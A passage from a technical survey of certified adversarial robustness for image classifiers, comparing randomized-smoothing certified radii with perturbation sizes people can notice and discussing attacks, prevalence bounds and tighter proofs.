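The proof constructs a base classifier that is hard to protect. For l_infinity and two classes, this classifier adds up all the values in the image and switches class when the total passes a threshold. The noise terms partly cancel, so the noise in the total has a standard deviation of only σ√d. An attacker who raises every value by ε raises the total by εd, because none of these changes cancel. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity is far from its mean, the threshold is at most σ√(d/(2(1 − p_A))) above the original total. The attacker can reach it with an ε of at most σ/√(2d(1 − p_A)), which shrinks as d grows.

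With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99 on a 224×224 colour image, this upper limit is 2.3 grey levels. Gaussian noise with the conversion above certifies 0.76 grey levels. Other independent noise of the same strength can therefore certify at most about three times as much, unless it also makes the base classifier more accurate. Kumar and colleagues tested that possibility on CIFAR-10 and found that p_A depended on the variance of the noise and hardly at all on its shape.

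Noise spread evenly over a cube does far worse, even though the l_infinity ball is a cube. Its l_infinity radius is below 2√3·σ/d, with d in place of √d. In this example, the bound is 0.003 of a grey level.

Blum and colleagues allowed any noise distribution, including one where the noise in neighbouring pixels is related. They proved that, to guarantee a fixed l_infinity radius for every base classifier, the noise must have a variance that grows in proportion to d in at least 99% of the values. They conclude that the l_infinity radius obtained by dividing an l_2 radius by √d is almost the best smoothing can guarantee. Their result establishes the rate of growth but is much less informative about the noise needed at a given image size. For 8 grey levels on a 224×224 image and a lead of 50 percentage points in the vote, their formula gives a minimum average noise level of 0.61, while Gaussian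 noise with the standard certificate needs 18.

Yang and colleagues let the noise distribution vary from one input to the next. They too found that the l_infinity radius can be at most a constant divided by √d, and that l_1 and l_2 radii cannot grow with d. Their theorem assumes that the noise never hides the difference between two inputs that are at least 1 apart in the chosen norm. They call this assumption very mild, but it is more demanding than it sounds under l_infinity, where two photographs are 1 apart if a single value differs by the full range. An image classifier rarely needs to detect such a difference, and noise strong enough to hide it may leave the photograph recognisable.

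### What higher resolution changes

The main counter-argument relies on that possibility. Cohen and colleagues proved that any smoothed classifier for small images can be turned into one for images with twice the width and height, with the same predictions and twice the l_2 radius. The new classifier averages each 2×2 block of pixels and passes the result to the old one. Averaging four independent noise terms halves their standard deviation, so the new classifier can use noise with standard deviation 2σ while the old one still receives noise with standard deviation σ. The vote shares stay the same, so the radius doubles with the noise.

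Doubling the width and height also doubles √d, so the l_infinity radius stays constant. For example, an l_2 radius of 0.5 on a 56×56 colour image converts to an l_infinity radius of 1.3 grey levels. After two doublings, the image is 224×224 and the l_2 radius is 2.0, which again converts to 1.3 grey levels. The noise has grown with √d, as Blum and colleagues say it must, without doing any harm. Consistent with this, they got similar curves of certified accuracy at all three sizes when they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32×32 to 48×48 and 64×64 and raised σ in proportion to √d.

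The drawback is that the new classifier never uses the extra detail. Kumar and colleagues point out that people usually collect high-resolution images for tasks that need it. When they compared versions of CIFAR-10 at 8×8, 16×16 and 32×32 pixels, the larger images had larger certified radii, even in norms where the formula predicts a decline. But the l_2 radius barely increased from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet at the same σ, so the converted radii fell almost as fast as the formula predicts.

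That test held σ fixed, but the counter-argument is that larger images allow a larger σ. Cohen and colleagues' results allow a fairer comparison that uses the best σ for each dataset. They certified 22% of CIFAR-10 images at an l_2 radius of 1.0 and 19% of ImageNet photographs at 2.0. The l_2 radius doubled for a similar share of images, even though ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes. But √d is seven times larger for ImageNet, and the larger radius made up for less than half of the resulting loss in the l_infinity guarantee, which fell from 4.6 grey levels to 1.3.

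### Ways round the limit

All three negative results, like the 2019 smoothing theorem, apply to certificates that use only the vote shares, so using more information about the base classifier could still give larger radii. Yang and colleagues mention an earlier algorithm that collects additional statistics, but it is about 100 times slower. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) derives tighter radii from local Lipschitz continuity, which bounds how fast the output can change near the particular input.

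Blum and colleagues suggested another approach in 2020, which is to reduce the number of dimensions before adding noise. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Partition-based Randomized Smoothing* (2024) proposes a partitioning scheme to ease the problem. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) argues that even the l_2 radius shrinks with d, citing an upper bound that contains the factor 5/√d. But the bound multiplies that factor by the typical length of the noise, which is about σ√d for Gaussian noise, so the √d terms cancel and the limit is roughly 5σ at any image size. A higher dimension therefore reduces l_2 radii only if it makes the noisy images harder to classify.

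Bound propagation works directly with l_infinity boxes, so it avoids the conversion, but it gives useful results only for fairly small networks.

### Shifts, rotations and patches

Some numbers show how large the one-pixel shift from the previous section can be. Take a 224×224 colour image whose left half is black and whose right half is white. Moving the edge sideways by one pixel changes one column of 224 pixels, or 672 values, from one extreme to the other. The l_2 length of that perturbation is √672, or 25.9. Here are some other changes for comparison:

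| Change to a 224×224 colour image | l_2 length | Largest change to one value |
|---|---|---|
| Brighten every value by 10 grey levels | 15 | 10 levels |
| Shift a black-and-white edge by one pixel | 26 | 255 levels |
| Rotate the same edge by one degree about the centre | about 26 | 255 levels |
| Put a black 20×20 patch on a white background | 35 | 255 levels |

At σ = 1, sampling can certify a radius of at most 3.81, so all of these changes fall far outside any certified ball. The classifier may well handle all of them correctly, but the certificate provides no evidence either way.

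A much larger l_2 ball would not solve the problem. A ball of radius 26 contains the one-pixel shift, but it also contains every possible repainting of a 14×14 square in the image. In a street scene, that is enough to turn a distant red traffic light green, so a classifier that gives the same answer throughout the ball has to ignore differences that matter.

Training for a larger l_p radius may reduce protection against these other changes. In *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*, Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022) cite two experimental studies in which data augmentation meant to improve l_p robustness made models less robust to transformations such as rotation, and vice versa. Neither study included models that are unaffected by rotation by design.

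### Certificates for particular changes

Researchers have therefore developed certificates for specific transformations. Schuchardt and Günnemann describe two main types. One computes a region that contains every image the transformation can produce and passes it through the network, as in bound propagation. The other smooths over the transformation's parameters rather than the individual pixels.

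Brightness is a simple case of the second type. Suppose we add the same random number, drawn with a standard deviation of 0.1, to every value in the image, and repeat this for many copies. If 99% of the copies get the same class, the usual formula gives a radius of 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.233. The prediction then stays the same if an attacker brightens or darkens the whole image by up to 59 grey levels, provided that no values are cut off at black or white. For a 224×224 colour image, a change of that size has an l_2 length of 90. The number of pixels does not affect the radius because the noise has only one dimension. But the certificate covers only uniform changes in brightness, so it does not protect against an attacker who alters a single pixel.

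Rotations are harder to certify because the smoothing proof relies on two changes in a row being equal to one larger change. A computer has to interpolate between pixels when it rotates an image, so two rotations of 5 degrees give a slightly different result from one rotation of 10 degrees. A valid certificate has to allow for that error.

Patches need a different approach, because the attacker can set the pixels inside the patch to anything. In 2020, Levine and Feizi published a certified defence that counts how many votes a patch can affect. Suppose the classifier votes 32 times on an image 32 pixels wide, and each vote uses only a vertical band 4 pixels wide, starting at a different column. A patch 5 pixels wide can touch at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of these bands. At worst, the attacker can move 8 votes from the leading class to the runner-up, so a lead of more than 16 votes is safe wherever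 the patch is. This certificate needs no random sampling and no limit on how strongly the patch changes the pixels. However, the classifier is less accurate because each vote depends on a narrow strip of the image.

If a transformation never changes a model's output, a certifier can use that fact to enlarge an ordinary l_2 certificate. Schuchardt and Günnemann did this for spatial data such as point clouds, the sets of coordinates that laser scanners produce. Suppose a classifier's output does not depend on an object's position, and its certified radius is 0.5 for an object made of two points on a line. An attacker moves the points by 10.3 and 9.9, a perturbation of length 14.3. The average movement, 10.1, only changes the object's position, so the certifier can subtract it. The remaining movements, 0.2 and −0.2, have a length of 0.28, so the certificate covers the attack. Schuchardt and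 Günnemann also proved that Gaussian smoothing preserves a model's invariance to shifts, rotations and reflections.

### Images and text together

Some systems receive several kinds of input at once. A safety filter, for example, may have to judge an image together with its caption, and a harmless caption can become an insult over certain pictures. An attacker can change the pixels by small amounts and also replace words, which are discrete. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a certificate that covers both changes together. It gives the size of the l_2 image perturbation that the filter is guaranteed to withstand when the attacker also changes up to a given number of words.

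They also show that separate certificates for the image and the text cannot be combined directly. Suppose the attacker can replace one word of a caption. The smoothing adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 to the image and hides the word in 75% of the copies, and the filter judges 80% of the copies "unsafe". If the attacker changes only the image, the verdict is guaranteed to hold up to a radius of 0.42. If the attacker changes only the word, the "unsafe" share can fall by at most 25 points, to 55%, so the verdict cannot change. But if the attacker replaces the word and also perturbs the image by 0.36, the guaranteed share falls to 35% and the verdict may change, even though each change is covered by its own certificate. With the word replaced, the verdict is guaranteed only up to an image radius of 0.10.

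Delattre and colleagues tested their method on pairs of images and captions that are harmless separately but harmful together. A competing approach, which keeps random parts of the image and the text, certified none of these pairs because the filter rarely detected the harm from the remaining parts.

Their certificates protect only the verdict "unsafe", and the operator can choose how many votes that verdict requires. In the example above, lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% of the votes would raise the radius for an attack on the image alone from 0.42 to 1.06, with the same base classifier and noise. But the filter would also block every harmless post that the base classifier labels unsafe in at least 10% of the noisy copies.

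## Certified radii compared with changes people cannot see

Whether attacks outside a certified ball are easy to notice depends on how large current certified radii are and how small a change people can detect. We have to put both on the same scale to compare them, because an l_2 length is hard to interpret without knowing how many values it is spread over.

### A common scale

If we spread an l_2 length evenly over all d values of an image, as in the norm conversion earlier, each value changes by 255 times the length divided by √d, in grey levels. The table gives the l_2 lengths of changing every value by one grey level and by eight, the most common l_infinity budget in tests against attacks.

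| Image | Values | One grey level everywhere | Eight grey levels everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit, 28×28, grey | 784 | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10, 32×32, colour | 3,072 | 0.22 | 1.74 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 64×64, colour | 12,288 | 0.43 | 3.48 |
| ImageNet, 224×224, colour | 150,528 | 1.52 | 12.2 |
| ImageNet, 256×256, colour | 196,608 | 1.74 | 13.9 |

An l_2 radius of 1.0 is equivalent to changing every pixel value by 9.1 grey levels on a digit, 4.6 on a CIFAR-10 image and 0.66 on a 224×224 photograph.

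The rounding in ordinary image files shows how small the ImageNet lengths are. Saving a photograph rounds each value to the nearest of 256 levels, with a typical error of 0.29 of a level. Over a 224×224 colour image, the errors have a combined l_2 length of about 0.44, and over a 256×256 image about 0.50. The smallest radius at which researchers usually report smoothing results on ImageNet is 0.5, so rounding alone moves a photograph about that far. A certificate of that size still has value, because rounding errors point in random directions and an attacker chooses the worst one. In the example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07.

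Notation can hide these differences. Work on Lipschitz-bounded networks often reports results at an l_2 radius of 36/255, or 0.14, which looks like an l_infinity budget of 36 grey levels. It is equivalent to changing every pixel value by 0.65 of a level on CIFAR-10 and 0.09 of a level on a 224×224 photograph. Cohen and colleagues similarly write their radius of 0.5 as 127/255. Image size can also differ between systems tested on the same dataset. Smoothed ImageNet classifiers that use a diffusion model commonly remove the noise at 256×256, where the same l_2 radius is equivalent to an even change about an eighth smaller than at 224×224.

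### Certified accuracy since 2019

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at 3.0. Most of the progress since then has come from using a diffusion model to remove the added noise before classification. The diffusion model estimates the noise imperfectly, so the cleaned image differs somewhat from the original, and the classifier may never have seen such images in training. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) address this in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* by adjusting the random noise in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, cleaning the image, and training the classifier to recognise the result.

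The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet for this system and three others. The last row converts each radius to a change spread evenly across a 224×224 image.

| System | 0.14 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | – | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | – | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |
| Sun and colleagues, 2025 | – | 61% | 48% | 17% | – |
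| Hu and colleagues, 2026 | 41% | – | 22% | – | – |
| Even change, in grey levels | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

The rows are not fully comparable. The first two use the best noise level for each radius, so no single classifier achieves all the figures in either row. Sun and colleagues' figures all come from one system that chooses the noise level for each image. In their tests, a diffusion-based classifier with σ fixed at 0.5 did better than that system at radii of 0.5 (64%) and 1.0 (52%), but certified nothing at 2.0, because the largest radius it could certify with 10,000 noisy copies of each image was 1.6. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each of their two radii. Their certificates have no failure probability, but their certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14 is well below smoothing's at 0.5.

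Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet photographs, so their 74% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. At a radius of 2.0, they report 40% for their method and 39% for an earlier way of training on cleaned images, which is no real difference. The improvement since 2019 is much too large to be due to sampling error. About half of the photographs had a certified radius of at least 0.5 in 2019, while 56% had one of at least 1.5 in 2025. But a change of size 1.5, spread evenly over a 256×256 image, is only 0.86 of a grey level.

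Radii on CIFAR-10 are smaller as l_2 lengths but larger as even changes:

| Radius | Even change, in grey levels | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.65 | 82% (Hu and colleagues) |
| 0.28 | 1.3 | 69% (Hu and colleagues) |
| 0.42 | 1.9 | 56% (Hu and colleagues) |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 63% (Hedayatnia and colleagues), 45% (Sun and colleagues) |
| 0.75 | 3.5 | 55% (Hedayatnia and colleagues), 34% (Sun and colleagues) |
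| 1.0 | 4.6 | 47% (Hedayatnia and colleagues) |
| 2.0 | 9.2 | 7% (Sun and colleagues) |

Results differ between papers partly because they use different classifiers with the denoiser. The same diffusion method, with no further training, certified 57% of images at a radius of 0.5 in Sun and colleagues' tests but 45% in Hedayatnia and colleagues', who used a different network. Progress at small radii has been slow. In 2019, SmoothAdv, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples for its smoothed version, reached 63% at 0.5 and 40% at 1.0. Six years later, Hedayatnia and colleagues only matched the result at 0.5, though they raised the one at 1.0 to 47%.

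On handwritten digits, they certified 92% of images at a radius of 1.25, which is equivalent to an even change of 11 grey levels.

### Measuring what people notice

Early estimates of what people can see came from researchers looking at their own examples. *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) shows the same perturbations at increasing strengths to estimate when they become visible. For one type of attack, the estimated limits were an average change of 15 per pixel and a largest single change of 100. The second limit is high because this attack concentrated its changes on the object in the picture.

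In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested with human participants whether pixel norms match human perception. Of the 32 attack papers they surveyed, 27 measured perturbations with a pixel norm. Half of those 27 did so because earlier papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the norm matched human perception.

Their experiment used three photographs, of a panda, a macaw and a cat, at 299×299 pixels. Participants used the arrow keys to strengthen a perturbation one step at a time, and submitted the image when it first looked different from the original, which they could go back to at any point. Each photograph had ten kinds of perturbation. Two came from standard attacks, PGD and FGSM, the second of which takes a single step along the gradient. The other eight moved a chosen set of values towards mid-grey, all by the same amount. To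 catch participants clicking through without looking, some trials switched abruptly to a very noisy image at step 20. The analysis used only the answers of the 42 participants, out of 68, who responded close enough to that step every time.

The table converts some of the median results to the scale used here:

| Perturbation | Photograph | Change to each altered value, in grey levels | l_2 length |
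|---|---|---|---|
| 96 scattered pixels | Panda | 31 | 2.1 |
| A block of 8×12 pixels | Cat | 35 | 2.3 |
| The red values of 288 pixels around the eyes | Cat | 37 | 2.5 |
| The red values of 288 scattered pixels | Cat | 62 | 4.1 |
| PGD attack | Macaw | about 2 | 4.1 |
| FGSM attack | Panda | about 4 | at least 8.1 |
| A block of 101×101 pixels | Cat | 12 | 8.2 |
| Every value in the image | Macaw | 8.5 | 17.3 |

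The l_2 length at which participants noticed a perturbation ranged from 2.1 to 17.3 across the perturbations in the table. When a perturbation altered a single value, many participants gave up without seeing a difference, even after that value had changed by 128 levels.

### Why no length marks the limit of visibility

A change with an l_2 length of 1.0 can move a single value from one extreme to the other or shift every value in a photograph by less than one grey level. Spread over a block of 8×12 pixels, it shifts each value by 15 levels, less than half the shift participants needed to notice the block on the cat.

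No l_p norm matches what people see, as Sen and colleagues showed with a comparison that covers all of these norms at once. If a perturbation changes s values by a levels each, its l_p norm is a · s^(1/p), so two perturbations with the same s and a have the same size in every l_p norm. If people's judgments followed any of these norms, people would begin to notice both perturbations at the same value of a. But in the cat photograph, participants noticed changes to 288 red values at 37 levels when the values were around the eyes, where people look, and at 62 levels when they were scattered. No l_p norm can reflect this difference, because none takes account of where a pixel is.

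Of the measures that Sen and colleagues compared, the l_3 norm matched human perception best, but still not well. Earth mover's distance, which measures how much brightness has to move and how far, also failed to match it. Structural similarity, a common measure of image quality, and a comparison of the two images' representations inside a neural network failed as well.

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports more favourable results for neural networks, from another just-noticeable-difference experiment. The experiment included l_2 and l_infinity attacks, as well as attacks that move pixels, alter colours or exploit image compression. It used LPIPS, a distance that compares how a network responds to two images. With an image network called AlexNet, LPIPS had a correlation of 0.94 with how easily people noticed the attacks. Even an untrained network matched people's judgments better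 than l_2 did.

The two results are compatible because the studies applied different standards. Sen and colleagues asked whether a measure gives the same threshold for every kind of change, and a measure can fail that test even if it ranks attacks well overall. LPIPS may therefore be useful for judging which attacks are more visible, but the certificates discussed here are stated in l_p norms, so a certified radius is not a guarantee about LPIPS.

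In the most recent of these studies, *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) measured how often people notice image perturbations at different l_infinity budgets. People almost always missed the smallest perturbations and sometimes noticed those of 4 and 8 levels. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that robustness to small budgets deserves more weight than it gets, because those are the attacks people overlook.

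This fits the earlier results. Participants in Sen and colleagues' study noticed the PGD perturbation at about 2 levels per value and the FGSM one at about 4, but they were looking for a difference and could compare each image with the original. A moderator who sees only the altered image would probably notice only a larger change.

### Which benchmark radii are invisible

Sen and colleagues' images were larger than those in most certification benchmarks, so we have to rescale their thresholds. If we shrink a photograph and keep its perturbation equally strong over the same share of the picture, the l_2 length falls in proportion to the width. This gives the following estimates for the shortest, PGD and longest thresholds in the table above:

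| Image size | 96 scattered pixels or equivalent | PGD attack | Every value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299×299 (measured) | 2.1 | 4.1 | 17.3 |
| 224×224 (estimated) | 1.5 | 3.1 | 12.9 |
| 32×32 (estimated) | 0.22 | 0.44 | 1.8 |

The estimates for 224×224 are rough, and those for 32×32 are little more than guesses, because people usually view such small images enlarged, with each pixel visible as a square. Three photographs are also too few to establish the shortest visible change. A faint square on a clear sky, for example, might be noticeable at a length below 1.5.

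With those reservations, the benchmark radii compare as follows:

| Images and norm | Radius | Compared with the thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, l_2 | 0.14, 0.5 and 1.0 | Below all three |
| ImageNet, l_2 | 2.0 | Above the shortest, below PGD |
| ImageNet, l_2 | 3.0 | About equal to PGD |
| CIFAR-10, l_2 | 0.14 | Below all three |
| CIFAR-10, l_2 | 0.28 and 0.42 | Above the shortest, at or below PGD |
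| CIFAR-10, l_2 | 0.5 and 1.0 | Above PGD, below a change to every value |
| CIFAR-10, l_2 | 2.0 | Above all three |
| CIFAR-10, l_infinity | 2 grey levels | About the level at which people noticed PGD |
| CIFAR-10, l_infinity | 8 grey levels | People notice some of these changes |
| Digits, l_infinity | 0.1 and 0.3 (25.5 and 76.5 grey levels) | Well above |

The premise that an attacker must make a visible change to exceed the certified radius therefore fails for ImageNet at the radii where certified accuracy is highest. Raising a photograph's certified radius from 0.5 to 1.0 rules out many more perturbations, but an attacker can still use one of length 1.5 or 2.5 that most people would miss. The premise has more support on CIFAR-10, where exceeding a radius of 1.0 probably requires a visible change if the perturbation resembles PGD noise. On digits, a network certified for an l_infinity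 budget of 0.1 withstands changes that people can see.

Even a radius above the PGD threshold leaves out some invisible changes. On a 224×224 photograph, moving every value towards mid-grey by 8 levels has a length of 12.2, and the median participant did not notice a change of that strength on the macaw. A certificate with a radius large enough to cover this change would also cover many plainly visible ones, such as turning a 7×7 black square white, which has a length of 12.1. The l_infinity budget of 8 grey levels also leaves out some invisible changes, such as the change of 30 levels to 96 scattered pixels that participants typically missed on the panda.

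### The attacks that succeed

Typical successful attacks on smoothed classifiers can lie well outside the certified ball and still be too small to see. In the experiments on certificate-aware attacks described earlier, the median successful perturbation on ImageNet had a length of 1.14 at σ = 0.5. At 224×224 this is equivalent to a uniform change of 0.75 of a grey level, and it is little more than a third of the estimated PGD threshold. At σ = 1 the median was 1.43, still under half the threshold. According to *Et Tu Certifications*, these perturbations were typically 127% and 157% longer than the certified radii, respectively.

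A tighter proof could not have prevented this, because the true robust radius was at most 1.14 for half of the photographs on which the attack succeeded at σ = 0.5. The attacked models were smoothed versions of a fairly small network. Newer diffusion-based systems have larger certified radii, so attacks on them may need larger perturbations.

The same attack needed relatively larger changes on smaller images. On CIFAR-10, the medians of 0.83 and 1.26 are equivalent to changing every pixel value by 3.8 and 5.8 grey levels, roughly two to three times the estimated PGD threshold. The medians on digits are equivalent to 18 and 20 levels. Someone comparing the altered images with the originals would probably notice many of these changes.

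Certifying against changes large enough to see on ImageNet requires more noise, and accuracy falls quickly as noise increases. Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* that smoothing can still certify only against small attacks. Their method uses the input image to guide the diffusion model through many denoising steps, and limits how much the result can depend on the input so that a certificate remains possible. They tested several diffusion-based systems on 250 ImageNet photographs and measured how many photographs each system classified correctly with a certificate of any size. The best result at each noise level was 62% at σ = 1, 47% at σ = 1.5 and 32% at σ = 2.

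With 100,000 noisy copies, σ = 2 allows a radius of at most 7.6, which is equivalent to changing every value in a 256×256 photograph by 4.4 grey levels. Participants only just noticed a larger change to every value in the macaw image, and covering that change at the same image size would require a radius of about 14.8 and a σ of at least 3.9.

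## What a larger radius says about how common small adversarial perturbations are

Attacks on smoothed ImageNet classifiers can succeed with perturbations too small to see, and all of these lie outside the certified balls. It is tempting to think that such perturbations become less common as certified radii grow. Whether that is true depends on what "common" means, since it can refer to three different quantities:

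- Prevalence at size t is the share of correctly classified inputs that have at least one prediction-changing perturbation of size t or less.
- Density is the share of all perturbations of a given size that change the prediction at one input.
- Ease of search is how little work an attack needs to find a successful perturbation.

Prevalence, the share of images that have a small adversarial perturbation, can be far higher than the chance that a random small perturbation succeeds. For a linear classifier on 32×32 colour images, at least one perturbation twice as long as an image's true radius r* changes the prediction, so the image counts towards prevalence. An attacker who knows the weights can find such a perturbation in one step. But a perturbation of that length in a random direction has less than a 1 in 10^190 chance of success, because in 3,072 dimensions almost every direction is nearly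 at right angles to the most effective one. A random perturbation would have to be about 24 times as long as r* to succeed even 1% of the time.

A certified radius R gives direct information only about prevalence. If R is larger than t, the input has no successful perturbation up to size t, so their density is also zero. If R is smaller than t, the certificate does not establish whether perturbations larger than R succeed, how many do, or how hard they are to find.

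### Upper and lower limits on prevalence

Measuring exactly how common small adversarial perturbations are would require the true radius of every input. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) note in *LiST* that computing this radius is NP-hard. Attacks can still give a lower bound on the prevalence of these perturbations, and certificates can give an upper bound.

Fix a size t and consider only the correctly classified inputs. If an attack changes the prediction with a perturbation of size t or less, the input counts towards prevalence. If the input has a certified radius above t, it does not count. Inputs on which both the attack and the proof fail could belong to either group. Therefore

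attack success rate at t ≤ prevalence at t ≤ 1 − certified share at t.

Suppose a model classifies 100 images correctly, an attack succeeds on 35 of them at size t, and a certifier proves that 40 others are safe at that size. Prevalence is then between 35% and 60%, because the status of the other 25 images is unknown. If a tighter proof certifies 50 images on the same model, the range narrows to 35–50%.

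Published certified accuracies count misclassified images in the total, so we divide them by ordinary accuracy to get the share of correctly classified images that were certified. At σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues classified 67% of ImageNet photographs correctly and certified 49% at a radius of 0.5. That is 73% of the correctly classified photographs, so at most 27% of them had an adversarial perturbation within that radius. At σ = 0.5, they classified 57% correctly and certified 37% at a radius of 1.0, so at most 35% of the correctly classified photographs had an adversarial perturbation within that larger radius.

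The attack results in *Et Tu Certifications* give lower limits on prevalence for other smoothed models. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, the certificate-aware attack succeeded on 63% of correctly classified photographs, and half of the successful perturbations had a length of 1.14 or less. At least 31% of correctly classified photographs therefore had an adversarial perturbation within that length. The limits of 35% and 31% come from different networks, so they are not a range for either network. But together they suggest that invisible adversarial perturbations exist for a substantial minority of photographs at this noise level, even with certified smoothing.

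The range can be very narrow, or so wide that it is almost useless. For the *CTBENCH* digit network trained with interval bounds, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy were almost equal, which leaves almost no uncertainty about its robustness at that budget. For the adversarially trained network, attacks rarely succeeded, but the certificates gave no upper limit below 100%.

Better attacks raise the lower limit. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) run a pool of attacks that each look for the shortest successful perturbation, and keep the shortest one found for each image. Adding an attack can only tighten the result. Running every attack in full takes a lot of compute, so they select a few and divide a fixed number of passes through the model among them. With 4,000 passes per image in l_2, their selection matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defences.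 But they can only measure how close an attack comes to the best result in their own pool. They can't detect a perturbation that every attack in the pool misses, and only a certificate can rule one out.

The ranking of models can also change with t, as the ranking by certified accuracy did for models A and B earlier. When Scionis and colleagues changed the perturbation size used for ranking, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in the l_2 ranking, and all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places in the l_infinity ranking.

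### Tighter proofs and changed models

In their 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues observe that current certificates are often too small to rule out imperceptible adversarial perturbations. They conclude that larger ones will "inherently decrease the risk of attack". We can test this claim on the 100 images by supposing that we know how many of them really have a successful perturbation of size t or less:

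| What changes | Attack succeeds on | Really vulnerable | Certified | Range for prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35 | 45 | 40 | 35–60% |
| A tighter proof | 35 | 45 | 50 | 35–50% |
| A stronger attack | 42 | 45 | 40 | 42–60% |
| Retraining that makes the model harder to fool | 22 | 30 | 50 | 22–50% |
| Retraining that only makes proofs easier | 38 | 47 | 50 | 38–50% |

Three of the rows have 50 certified images each, but they have 45, 30 and 47 vulnerable images. The tighter proof leaves the same 45 images vulnerable, and the same attack still succeeds on the same 35 of them. Taking more noisy samples for a smoothed classifier has the same effect. The claim is therefore wrong for any method that enlarges certificates without changing the model.

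The tighter proof still helps the defender, because it lets the system answer more often. If the system answers only when it can certify the prediction at size t, it declines 50 of these images instead of 60. The tighter proof doesn't lower the risk of an attacker changing an answer within that limit, which was already zero.

Retraining or adding noise can reduce the number of vulnerable images, but the certificates alone do not prove that it has. In the table, the original model might have had as few as 35 vulnerable images. If a new model correctly classifies the same 100 images, we would need to certify more than 65 of them to be sure that fewer are vulnerable. In general, the upper limit on the new model's number of vulnerable images has to be below the old model's lower limit.

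Cohen and colleagues made this kind of comparison by training an ordinary network with the same architecture as their base classifier and attacking it with DeepFool. The smoothed classifiers' certified accuracy was substantially higher than the ordinary network's accuracy under attack. This is strong evidence that smoothing made the system harder to fool, because a stronger attack could only lower the ordinary network's accuracy, while the smoothed classifiers' true robust accuracy is at least the certified figure, apart from rare sampling errors. The CIFAR-10 results described earlier, where attackers needed larger perturbations after σ was doubled, also support this conclusion.

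### Certificates borrowed from neighbouring points

The 2022 method described earlier gives a tighter proof of this kind by using the certified ball of a nearby point. Cullen and colleagues use gradients of the vote shares to search for the most useful point.

The method has two extensions. One adds a third ball on the opposite side of the image, so that the balls together cover a larger region around it. The other excludes points with a pixel darker than black or brighter than white, since these aren't possible images. If the nearest uncovered point is one of these, the certificate can extend to the nearest uncovered point that is a possible image. Using more than three balls is impractical because the number needed to close the remaining gap grows exponentially with the number of pixel values. On Tiny-ImageNet, the search increased the time per image from 0.12 seconds to between 1.1 and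 8 seconds, depending on the variant.

Part of the gain probably comes from sampling. With exact vote shares, the smoothing radius can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, because of the Lipschitz property described earlier. A point at distance d from the image therefore has a radius of at most the image's own radius plus d. The method then subtracts d, so the result can't exceed the image's own radius. The earlier example, in which a point 0.1 away had a radius of 0.7 and the image itself only 0.5, can arise only when the certifier estimates the vote shares from samples.

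Such a gain can still be valid, because sampling usually understates the radius. In an earlier example, using 1,000 noisy copies reduced the radius by about 15%. The average gain on Tiny-ImageNet, where the certifier also used 1,000 copies per point, was 5%, well within that reduction. But the search compares many estimated radii and keeps the largest, so it favours estimates that are too high by luck. To keep the stated confidence, a certifier would have to divide the permitted failure probability α among all the points it tries. The two extensions can enlarge the certificate even with exact vote shares.

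Calculating a larger guarantee does not change the classifier that an attacker faces if the attacker cannot see the guarantee. Cullen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that larger guarantees inherently make a system harder to attack, especially for an attacker who cannot see them.

The same work also tested the method on networks trained with MACER, a training method that rewards a large radius. MACER changes the model itself, and the neighbouring balls then added about 4 percentage points to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. A curve of certified accuracy can therefore reflect both a change in the classifier and a better proof about it.

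### The gap between certificates and attacks

A tighter proof can increase a certified radius only up to the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Cohen and colleagues tested how much room this leaves for a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25. For each correctly classified photograph with a certified radius R, they used a variant of PGD to search for an adversarial example within 1.5R and within 2R. The attack succeeded on 17% of photographs at 1.5R and 53% at 2R, so for at least 53% of them, no valid proof could certify more than twice the existing radius. For the other 47%, the true radius may be more than 2R, or the attack may have missed an adversarial example within that distance.

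In *Et Tu Certifications*, successful certificate-aware attacks on digits were typically at a distance 82% greater than the certified radius at σ = 0.5 and 90% greater at σ = 1. These gaps fall between those given earlier for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The study uses them as a guide to how much certificates could still improve, and suggests that certificates become looser as noise increases.

A gap can be wide because the proof is loose or because the attack is weak. For the same digit classifier at σ = 0.5, with certificates from the same procedure, the gap was 82% with the certificate-aware attack and 2,417% with DeepFool. The ImageNet results do not clearly support the suggestion about noise. When σ rose from 0.5 to 1, the gap widened for the certificate-aware attack but narrowed from 211% to 188% for PGD, even though PGD succeeded on a larger share of photographs.

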